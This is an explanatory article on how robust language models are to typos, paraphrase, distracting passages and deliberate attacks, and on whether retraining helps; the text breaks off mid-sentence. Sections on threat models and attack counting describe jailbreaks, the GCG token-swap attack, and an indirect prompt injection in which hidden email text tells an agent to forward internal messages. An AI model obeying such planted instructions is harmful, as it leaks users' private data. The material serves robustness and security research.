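# Robustness of language models to adversarial and noisy inputs, and what iterated retraining adds

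## What does it mean for a language model to be robust?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many text filters and coding assistants, and agents that read email or browse the web and then act on a user's behalf. All of them can fail when the input changes in a way that should make no difference, such as a misspelt word, an irrelevant paragraph or a sentence planted by an attacker. Robustness is how well a model keeps its correct or safe behaviour under a stated set of such changes. A common remedy for poor robustness is to find inputs that break the model, train it on them and attack it again. Whether this works depends a good deal on which changes one considers and how one counts the failures.

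### How a model reads and answers

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the right answers, computes an error called the loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. To make these adjustments, the program uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Someone with a copy of the model can also compute the gradient for the input's embeddings and use it to choose which tokens to swap to increase the loss.

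Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do one narrow job. That job is often classification, in which the model reads a text and picks a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", from a fixed list. A text-generating model instead assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the same prompt gives much the same answer every time, and higher settings make the answers vary more.

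Classifiers and text generators are closely related. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned text generators into classifiers by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a label, then fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task. Classifiers are easier to study because a program can check a label against the right answer. Free text needs a person or a judge model (a second model that decides whether the answer counts as a failure), and judges make mistakes.

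The definition of robustness depends on whether the model classifies or generates text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a classifier's robustness as the expected probability that its decision stays the same under small changes to the input. A text generator makes no single decision, so Maloyan compares its next-token probabilities before and after the change at each step, using a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Both definitions measure stability. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is perfectly stable, so correctness has to be measured separately.

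### Noise, unfamiliar wording and attack

Three kinds of input can make a company's spam filter fail. The first is noise, which is an input error that nobody chose in order to make the model fail. For example, a colleague writes "metting moved to thrusday" and the filter marks the message as spam. The second is ordinary usage that is rare in the text the model learned from. The filter might also reject a message from a supplier in Yorkshire who writes that the shop is open "nine while five", which is a normal way to say "nine until five" there. The third is adversarial input, which somebody searched for or wrote so that a model would fail on it. For example, a spammer has a program try thousands of small changes to an advertisement until one version gets through.

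Researchers divide these categories slightly differently. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, groups natural changes together as cases where the data differ from the training data, and separates them from deliberate perturbations. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which covers models that process sound, distinguishes background noise and accents from equivalent rewordings, and both from attacks. Labels can also be misleading. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark of health-care questions, uses "adversarial noise" to mean subtle, fluent changes that can mislead a model, and tests colloquial wording separately.

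An input is adversarial because of how someone chose it. The simplest attack that Howe and colleagues ran appends ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary. These look like noise, but the program keeps drawing new sets of ten until the model fails or the search reaches its limit. A stronger attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), relies less on chance. It starts from ten arbitrary tokens, uses the gradient to shortlist promising single-token swaps, keeps the best candidate and repeats.

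No one chooses noise to make a model fail, so the useful measure of robustness to it is the average failure rate. If a filter wrongly discards one in a thousand misspelt emails in testing, users can expect to lose roughly the same share. The average needs the right weights, though, because failures on unfamiliar wording may fall almost entirely on speakers of one dialect, who can then face a high failure rate even when the overall rate is low.

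An attacker does steer. Suppose an advertisement has 1,000 possible rewordings, of which ten get past the filter. The average failure rate is 1%, but a spammer who finds one of the ten can send that version every time. For attacks, then, the relevant figure is the worst case, which counts an input as a failure if any allowed change to it breaks the model:

- average case: the expected failure rate over inputs and over changes drawn from some distribution;
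- worst case: the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change causes a failure.

Testers usually can't determine a model's worst-case behavior because there are too many possible inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single message has about 10^47 possible ten-token endings. A search can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the model has no failures.

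### Threat models, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The allowed changes must be specified, since an attacker free to change anything could replace the whole email. A threat model specifies them, along with the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) give a fairly complete threat model for the attacking model they trained. Its goals include stealing simulated private data and running untrusted code. It usually sees the user's latest message and the document or search result where the attack will go. It may alter one search result or other tool output, or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions. It may try its attack on the target model a limited number of times. The same target model may look much more or less robust if any of these terms change.

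Threat models also separate the two attacks that matter most for current systems. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in a prompt or in outside content to override those of the developer or the user. Wallace and colleagues call the injection direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the reader to forward a month of internal messages. When a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular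 victim.

A model can refuse a jailbreak without losing anything of value, because the request itself is harmful. In the inbox example, however, the user's request is reasonable, so the agent has to ignore the planted text, keep using the rest of the email and finish the job. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence keeps the messages safe but leaves the summary unwritten, and anyone able to send an email could then disable it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, therefore measure how often the agent carries out the planted task, how often it completes the user's task while under attack, and how often it does so when there is no attack. An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the other two.

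### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of test cases that the model handled correctly before the attack and fails after it. For classifiers, Howe and colleagues count the examples that the model labeled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. For text generators, they test only harmful questions that the model refused to answer before the attack. They set these conditions because a mistake on an attacked input might otherwise reflect a lack of ability rather than the attack.

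Their own figures show how much this matters. The smallest text generator they tested, with half a billion weights, correctly handled about 56% of the harmful questions when asked plainly, and the largest, with 14 billion, about 98%. Suppose an attack then broke a tenth of each model's refusals. By the definition above, both would have an attack success rate of 10%. Counting every harmful answer would instead give about 50% for the small model and 12% for the large one, because the small model already gave many more harmful answers before the attack.

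The rule also removes some bad test questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models were counted as failing between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work, so a model was not wrong to answer them.

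Counting only the cases a model got right before the attack means that each model faces a different test. A weak model's remaining cases are the ones it found easy, and these may be harder to break than the borderline cases a better model also got right. The success rate should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy before the attack. Not every study restricts the count this way. He and colleagues divide by all attacked tasks, which probably makes little difference for injections, since an agent would be unlikely to forward a month of messages without an injected instruction.

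### One try and a hundred tries

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because most studies count how many of the attacker's goals were met, not how many attempts succeeded. An attacker may have many attempts at each goal. If 1% of all rewordings of a request break a model, a single random try has a 1% chance of success. The chance that a hundred independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. In general, if each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

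Comparisons between jailbreaks can mislead when the methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a case in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. The new method sampled 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, while the old one sampled only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, sampling 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

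Measuring how often an attack succeeds at least once in k tries is appropriate when a single success does the damage. Some attackers instead need a method to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives the probability that all k tries succeed as p^k, where p is the probability that one try succeeds, so a method that works 90% of the time works ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

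The 63% figure assumes that tries are independent and that every request is equally likely to succeed in breaking the model. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate per try is still 1%, but a hundred tries at each request succeed only on that one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between by letting the success probability vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that have failed on all N tries then shrinks roughly as N^−α, far more slowly than the exponential decline under equal odds. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate is again 1%, but about 22% of requests succeed within a hundred tries and about 37% within a thousand,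 compared with 63% and practically 100% under equal odds.

Measurements show the same slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card covers two later models, tested with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios.

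| Model | Success per try | Tries | Expected at equal, independent odds | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | nearly 40 of 40 scenarios | 27 of 40 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | about 18 of 40 scenarios | 7 of 40 | Anthropic |

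For Opus 4.5, the simple formula works fairly well at ten tries but badly at a hundred, because by then the attacks have already succeeded on the easy cases and only the harder ones remain. The Opus 5 row mixes two systems, since a safety filter passed 57% of its requests to an older model. The same gap appears for Sonnet 5, which answered all its own requests.

Repeated attempts may also not count as separate attempts. If the prompt is fixed and the temperature is zero, a hundred attempts will mostly repeat the same response. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting the distinct responses.

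An attacker can also benefit when each attempt depends on earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could see the earlier results. The sequence broke more cases, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. A success rate measured with independent attempts may therefore understate what a patient attacker can do.

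The same caution applies to a long run of failed attacks. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection against an AI email assistant did not guarantee that it would withstand someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts had been independent samples from one population of attacks, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of further attempts from that population below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply to a better attacker, whose attempts come from a different population.

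## How much do typos and other noise hurt today's models, and does training on noise help?

Researchers measure the effect of noise by adding errors that don't change the meaning to questions with known answers, then checking how much a model's accuracy falls. With one typo for every ten words, recent models of modest size typically lose between 4% and 10% of their score, though some lose far more. Training on noise recovers part of the loss, mainly when the training errors resemble the ones users make.

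### Typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing errors. It replaces letters with their neighbours on each language's keyboard, drops or adds letters, and swaps adjacent letters only if different hands would type them. It leaves numbers alone, since changing a digit could change the right answer. They used it to add typos to reading, reasoning, arithmetic and translation questions in 12 languages, and tested 18 models with publicly downloadable weights.

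At a typo rate of 10%, the relative loss in Google's Gemma family fell from 9.9% for the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 3.7% for the largest (12 billion). Loss also fell with size in the OLMo family. In Alibaba's Qwen family, however, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%, so a bigger model isn't always more robust to typos.

The averages hide large differences between tasks and languages. Typos barely affected Qwen's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but they hurt its multi-step arithmetic much more. At the same 10% typo rate, Gemma's score fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but rose by 2% in English. Typos probably didn't help with English, so a difference of that size may well be chance. The Russian and Bengali losses are less likely to be chance, and a company that tested its chatbot only with English typos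 would miss them.

Instruction tuning, fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, raised scores but did not appear to make models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' arithmetic scores still fell from about 48% to 33% when the typo rate reached 40%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and misspelt questions either.

Noise can also affect models of similar size very differently. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small open-weight models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Each model had to pick the purpose of each request, such as setting an alarm, from a list of 60. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean requests, swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 percentage points on average. Typos lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 11.7 points,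 but lowered the score of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, by only 1.3.

That ratio makes the newer model look better than it was. With typos, Qwen2-7B fell from 71.8% to about 60% and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 62.4% to about 61%, so someone who types badly would have found the two about equally useful. The exact ratio is also uncertain, because Qwen2.5-7B's 1.3-point drop is only six or seven requests and the researchers drew just one random set of typos.

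Converting the requests to lower case left the scores of all 28 models exactly the same. The requests were most likely in lower case already, since a real change to the text would almost certainly have altered at least a few of the models' 14,000 answers. If so, the result is little evidence of how models handle missing capitals.

### Spacing and paraphrase

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It included two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows the accuracy lost to the most harmful change of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding means adding characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question.

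| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The commercial models did about as badly as the open-weight ones on word-level changes, but much better on padding. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use.

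Each figure reflects the most harmful change in its group, so it overstates the drop in performance an ordinary user would see. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, by only about 2%. The paraphrase figures, however, may understate the harm from people's own rewordings. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

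Asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more robust. Under the most damaging word-level changes, it lost an average of 2.38 points, down from 2.79.

Some apparent failures on noisy inputs are failures to answer in the expected format. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, added stray spaces to multiple-choice prompts, for instance after the word "Answer:". The smallest Gemma 3 model's score on a five-option test of common sense fell from 43% to 0%. Guessing would have scored about 20%, so the model must have been replying in a form that the scoring program rejected. Its score returned to just over 40% when the researchers told it which answers were allowed and restricted its output to match. This fix needs no retraining, but it only works where the possible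 answers are known in advance.

### One right answer and sixteen right answers

Models can also be inconsistent when the input contains no errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family share the same task but differ in names, clause order or layout.

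The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each. If a model got c of its six answers to a version right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The family's score is the product of these chances across the four versions. The measure is strict because a single wrong answer in 24 cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

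| Model | One answer right | All sixteen right | All sixteen, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-answer accuracy raised to the sixteenth power. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Asking again can help only with the second kind.

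Errors cluster much less within families. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four versions had been unrelated, it would have answered all sixteen correctly 77.4% of the time, close to the measured 80.5%. A model that fails one version can therefore usually answer the others correctly. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Evidently, a small change to a question can cause models from several companies to fail.

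These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the right answer can differ between versions, so some versions may be harder. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. On the families without pictures, the nine best models got all sixteen answers right 83% to 97% of the time. A person answering one of the original questions was right 91% of the time, but the researchers didn't test anyone sixteen times.

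### Training on misspelt text

The obvious remedy is to train on misspelt text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on translation models far smaller than today's. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. One German-to-English model's score fell from 34.8 on clean text to 14.0 when they replaced about 40% of the words with real misspellings, taken from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing.

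They then trained a simpler model on different kinds of noise. It represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, so scrambling the letters makes no difference to it. For the keyboard typos, a program replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key. These are the BLEU scores for French:

| Training text | Scrambled text (same as clean for this model) | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
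|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Real misspellings | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Both | 31.3 | 26.9 | 24.2 |

Training on one kind of error helped a lot with that kind but hardly at all with the other. Training on real misspellings also lowered the score on clean text by more than seven points. The German results were less consistent, and training on keyboard typos halved the score on real misspellings. A more complex model handled every kind of noise after training on a mixture.

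Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that the right mixture of artificial misspellings can stand in for real ones, which are hard to collect for every language and group of users. During training they left 60% of words alone and gave the rest one random error each: a deleted, added or replaced letter, or a swapped pair. They changed the errors on every pass through the data but did not select ones that the model had failed on.

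They then tested the models on real misspellings. With 39% of the German words misspelt, noise training raised the score from 12.5 to 23.3. The score on clean text had been 34.2, so the training recovered half of the loss caused by the misspellings. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

Deleted letters mattered most in the training mixture. Without them, the German score fell back to 15.0, whereas leaving out swapped letters made almost no difference. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial noise included neither deleted nor added letters, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Deleting or adding a letter shifts the letters after it, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to rely less on exact letter positions.

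The benefit of training on noise depends on how often people misspell words. When 2.4% of the German words were misspelt, it raised the score by 0.2 points but lowered the score on clean text by 0.7 points, so a service whose users make few mistakes would have gained nothing.

The training also didn't reliably help with posts from the discussion site Reddit. The translation score rose by half a point from French to English and fell by half a point from English to French. Reddit posts differ from edited text mostly through slang, new words and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", and training on random spelling errors doesn't prepare a model for those. Similarly, a spam filter trained on typos could still reject an email from a Yorkshire supplier who writes "nine while five" to mean "nine until five".

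The text used to train today's models already contains many typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why their realistic typos did less harm than random ones. At a typo rate of 70%, a Gemma model with 4 billion weights solved 38.8% of arithmetic problems with keyboard-based typos, but only 12.0% with random typos. That would fit Belinkov and Bisk's finding that models mainly learn to handle the kinds of errors in their training data. However, the same model solved only 16.4% with errors taken from real Wikipedia edits, which fits less well. Some of those edits change a word's meaning, so this comparison is inconclusive.

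### Irrelevant and misleading passages

Noise can also be a whole passage. Many chatbots search documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, and some of those passages are useless or wrong. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, gave models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with a second passage. The second passage was irrelevant, on the right subject but without the answer, or a copy of a correct passage with a false answer swapped in.

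Their training method is adaptive in the sense that it responds to the model's current weaknesses. For each training question, it computes the model's loss on all four versions of the prompt and updates the weights using mainly the version with the highest loss. The main part of the formula is

L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest of the four losses. The second term discourages the model from doing much better on one version than on another. The model also learns to identify which kind of distraction it has been given.

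The table shows F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Answer passage alone | With irrelevant passage | With related passage | With false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| No distractions | 80.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Fixed mix of distractions | 85.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
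| Adaptive | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, with no distractions in the training data, cut the loss caused by irrelevant passages from 9.4 points to 1.0. The other two distractions needed noise training. The worse of the two lowered performance by 7.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.4 after training on a fixed mix and 2.0 after adaptive training.

Most of the added robustness therefore came from including distractions at all, and choosing the hardest one each time contributed little. Adaptive training did raise scores by about two points overall, but roughly half a point of that came from the extra task of identifying distractions. The fixed mix also had an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, because it used four versions of each question instead of one. Fang and colleagues tested the same three kinds of distraction they trained on, so the gains may not carry over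 to other kinds.

### Correcting the input first

Instead of retraining the model, a developer can clean up the text before it reaches the model. Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelt text through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and passed the result to Google Translate. This recovered 32% of the lost quality in German and 18% in French, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. For Czech, the spell-checker often listed many possible word forms, and choosing the right one requires understanding the grammar.

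Noise training did better in all three languages, recovering 50%, 28% and 21% in Karpukhin and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different translation systems. Spell-checkers of that period also used less context than a language model can.

In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had a language model correct the errors in each question and then answer the corrected version, following automatically generated instructions at both steps. They tested this mostly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On simple algebra problems, misspelt words cut accuracy from 95.7% to 89.2%, and correction alone brought it back to 94.7%. A dictionary-based spell-checker lowered accuracy further, to 86.4%, partly because it replaced words that mattered to the problem. On a harder set of algebra questions, the model's corrections recovered only about a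 fifth of the lost accuracy.

Correcting the question and answering it have to be separate steps. When the researchers told the model to do both in a single reply, accuracy on the simple problems fell to 83.7%, worse than with no correction at all. The full method used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens per question as simply asking.

For stronger models, that overhead is hard to justify if typos are the only problem. On the harder algebra set, misspellings lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 254, and lowered the reasoning model o3-mini's by 0.8. o3-mini did slightly worse with the full method than with no method. But irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.7 points, and the method recovered 7.1 of those points.

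Correction works with any model, including one whose weights the developer can't change, but it adds to the cost of answering every question. Retraining requires access to the weights but adds little cost afterward. It therefore suits a small open-weight model that handles many badly typed messages, provided the errors in the training data resemble the ones its users make.

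## Why do small changes to the input break a model?

Researchers have proposed different explanations for different kinds of failure. Typos cause trouble partly because of how software splits text into tokens. Jailbreaks and prompt injections have more to do with how developers train chatbots and feed text to them. More training examples can remove some of these weaknesses but not others.

### Unfamiliar tokens

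The program that cuts text into tokens, the tokeniser, usually gives a common word its own token and builds rarer words from pieces. Most misspellings are rare, so one slip can replace a familiar token with several pieces that the model has seldom seen together. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, show how real tokenisers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro":

| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
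|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

When a typo swaps two letters in "doctor", the Llama tokeniser splits the word into three fragments. The model no longer receives the embedding it learned for "doctor" and has to infer the word from those fragments. ByT5 reads English one letter at a time, so the same typo only swaps two of its tokens.

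Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect in five families of tokenisers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. Corrupting 10% of the characters altered six to ten times as many tokens as corrupting 10% of the words, partly because a text has several times more characters than words.

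They also gave the same final training to four text encoders, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the encoder that reads single characters kept 70% of its clean score, while the three that read word pieces kept 49% to 55%. The encoders also differed in their earlier training, so the way they split text may not explain the whole gap. With 10% of the words missing instead, all four kept 85% to 90%.

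Altıntaş and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training 14 language models with the same design, starting weights and mix of training text, but different tokenisers. The ByT5 model, which reads single letters, did little better than average on English noise such as typos and scanning errors, losing 14% of its accuracy against an average of 15%. It had a larger advantage on ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes, losing 4% against an average of 11%. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, which builds words from pieces but limits how many ways it can split the same word. Consistent splitting may therefore matter more than small pieces, although the TokenMonster model was also the least accurate on clean questions.

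Another way to isolate the tokeniser's effect is to keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens, for example by feeding in "cat" as "c" and "at". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73%. A strong model can evidently read most correctly spelt words from unfamiliar pieces, so unfamiliar tokens probably explain only part of the harm from typos.

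Some spelling errors cause wrong answers without producing unfamiliar tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models got the answer wrong. Both words normally have their own tokens, so the problem was that the typo had produced a different word.

### How a change spreads through the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so changing one token can affect the hidden states of all later tokens.

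Training somewhat reduces this effect. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and measured how far typos or unusual splits moved the hidden state of a prompt's last token. The average shift shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. That last step only rescales the previous layer's values, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that the model reverses the reduction made in earlier layers.

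In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that make these repairs. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions that each model had answered correctly, then inserted one random character into the most important word of each definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and to 95% for one with 27 billion.

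A typo such as "youneg" also adds a token, since the tokeniser splits it into "you" and "neg". To separate the effect of the misspelling from that of the extra token, Tsuji and colleagues compared the typo with the correct word split into "y" and "oung". They then picked out the 0.5% of neurons (the individual units in a layer) that responded most specifically to typos. Switching these off in the smaller model cut accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, but also on clean ones from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons made little difference. The model therefore seems to correct typos with neurons it also uses to process ordinary text.

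*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared six kinds of change in four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. The table shows how much the smallest GPT-2 model's continuation of a passage changed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Change to the passage | 5% changed | 30% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
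| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because changing 5% of characters damages more than a fifth of five-letter words, while changing 5% of words damages only one in twenty. A continuation can also change without getting worse.

The study traced the damage by running the model on a corrupted passage while replacing one attention head's output with its output on the clean passage. Restoring heads that tend to copy tokens towards the output repaired the most damage. Those heads may pass corrupted tokens along, or they may have more influence on the output in general.

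Chan and colleagues also tested whether deliberately chosen changes do more harm than random ones. They picked positions in the text at random and used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each. They tried all 50 and kept the one that raised the model's loss the most. For comparison, they put random tokens at the same positions.

With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the tokens the attack chose changed the continuation by 0.24 to 0.26 across the six models, against 0.18 for random tokens. With up to 30% replaced, the gap narrowed to between 0.03 and 0.07, perhaps because random tokens had already ruined much of the text. The chosen tokens also raised the loss more than random ones in every model, but that is weaker evidence because the attack selected them to raise the loss.

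The gradient alone was a rough guide. At the 30% rate, using only the top candidate from the gradient gave GPT-2 a loss of 8.9, compared with 8.5 for random tokens. Trying 50 candidates raised the loss to 11.0, so even an attacker with a copy of the model's weights gains a lot from testing changes on the model. These experiments show that a model is much more sensitive to some replacements than to others, but they don't show why.

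### Shortcuts in the training data

One reason is that a model may rely on cues that happen to predict the right answer in its training data. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. In one pair from SNLI, a widely used dataset, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis says that at least three people are on the dock, which follows from the premise.

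In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a model that saw only the hypotheses labelled 69% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, although nobody should be able to do the task without the premise. Guessing would have scored about 33%, and the model scored 88% when it saw both sentences.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) attributes the clues to the instructions given to the people paid to write the hypotheses, which led them to use certain words for certain labels. Negating a sentence, for instance, is an easy way to contradict it. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words a hypothesis-only model most strongly associated with contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". A model that relied on these words might label "Nobody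 on the dock is alone" a contradiction, although it is true of the woman and the two men.

The problem occurs in more than one dataset, and in text written by models as well as by people. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the test to ten datasets and recommended reporting the result for every new dataset. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models word their hypotheses in some of the same ways.

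A high hypothesis-only score proves that the clues exist, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. Testing that requires pairs in which the clue points to the wrong answer, because ordinary test questions usually contain the same clues as the training data. Shortcuts also don't explain why swapping two letters in "doctor" hurts a model's performance.

### Predictive but fragile features

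Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made a broader argument about image classifiers. They proposed that many attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the right label but that people can't see. They define a feature f as any number computed from an input x, and write the label y as +1 or −1. With E standing for the average over the data, a feature is

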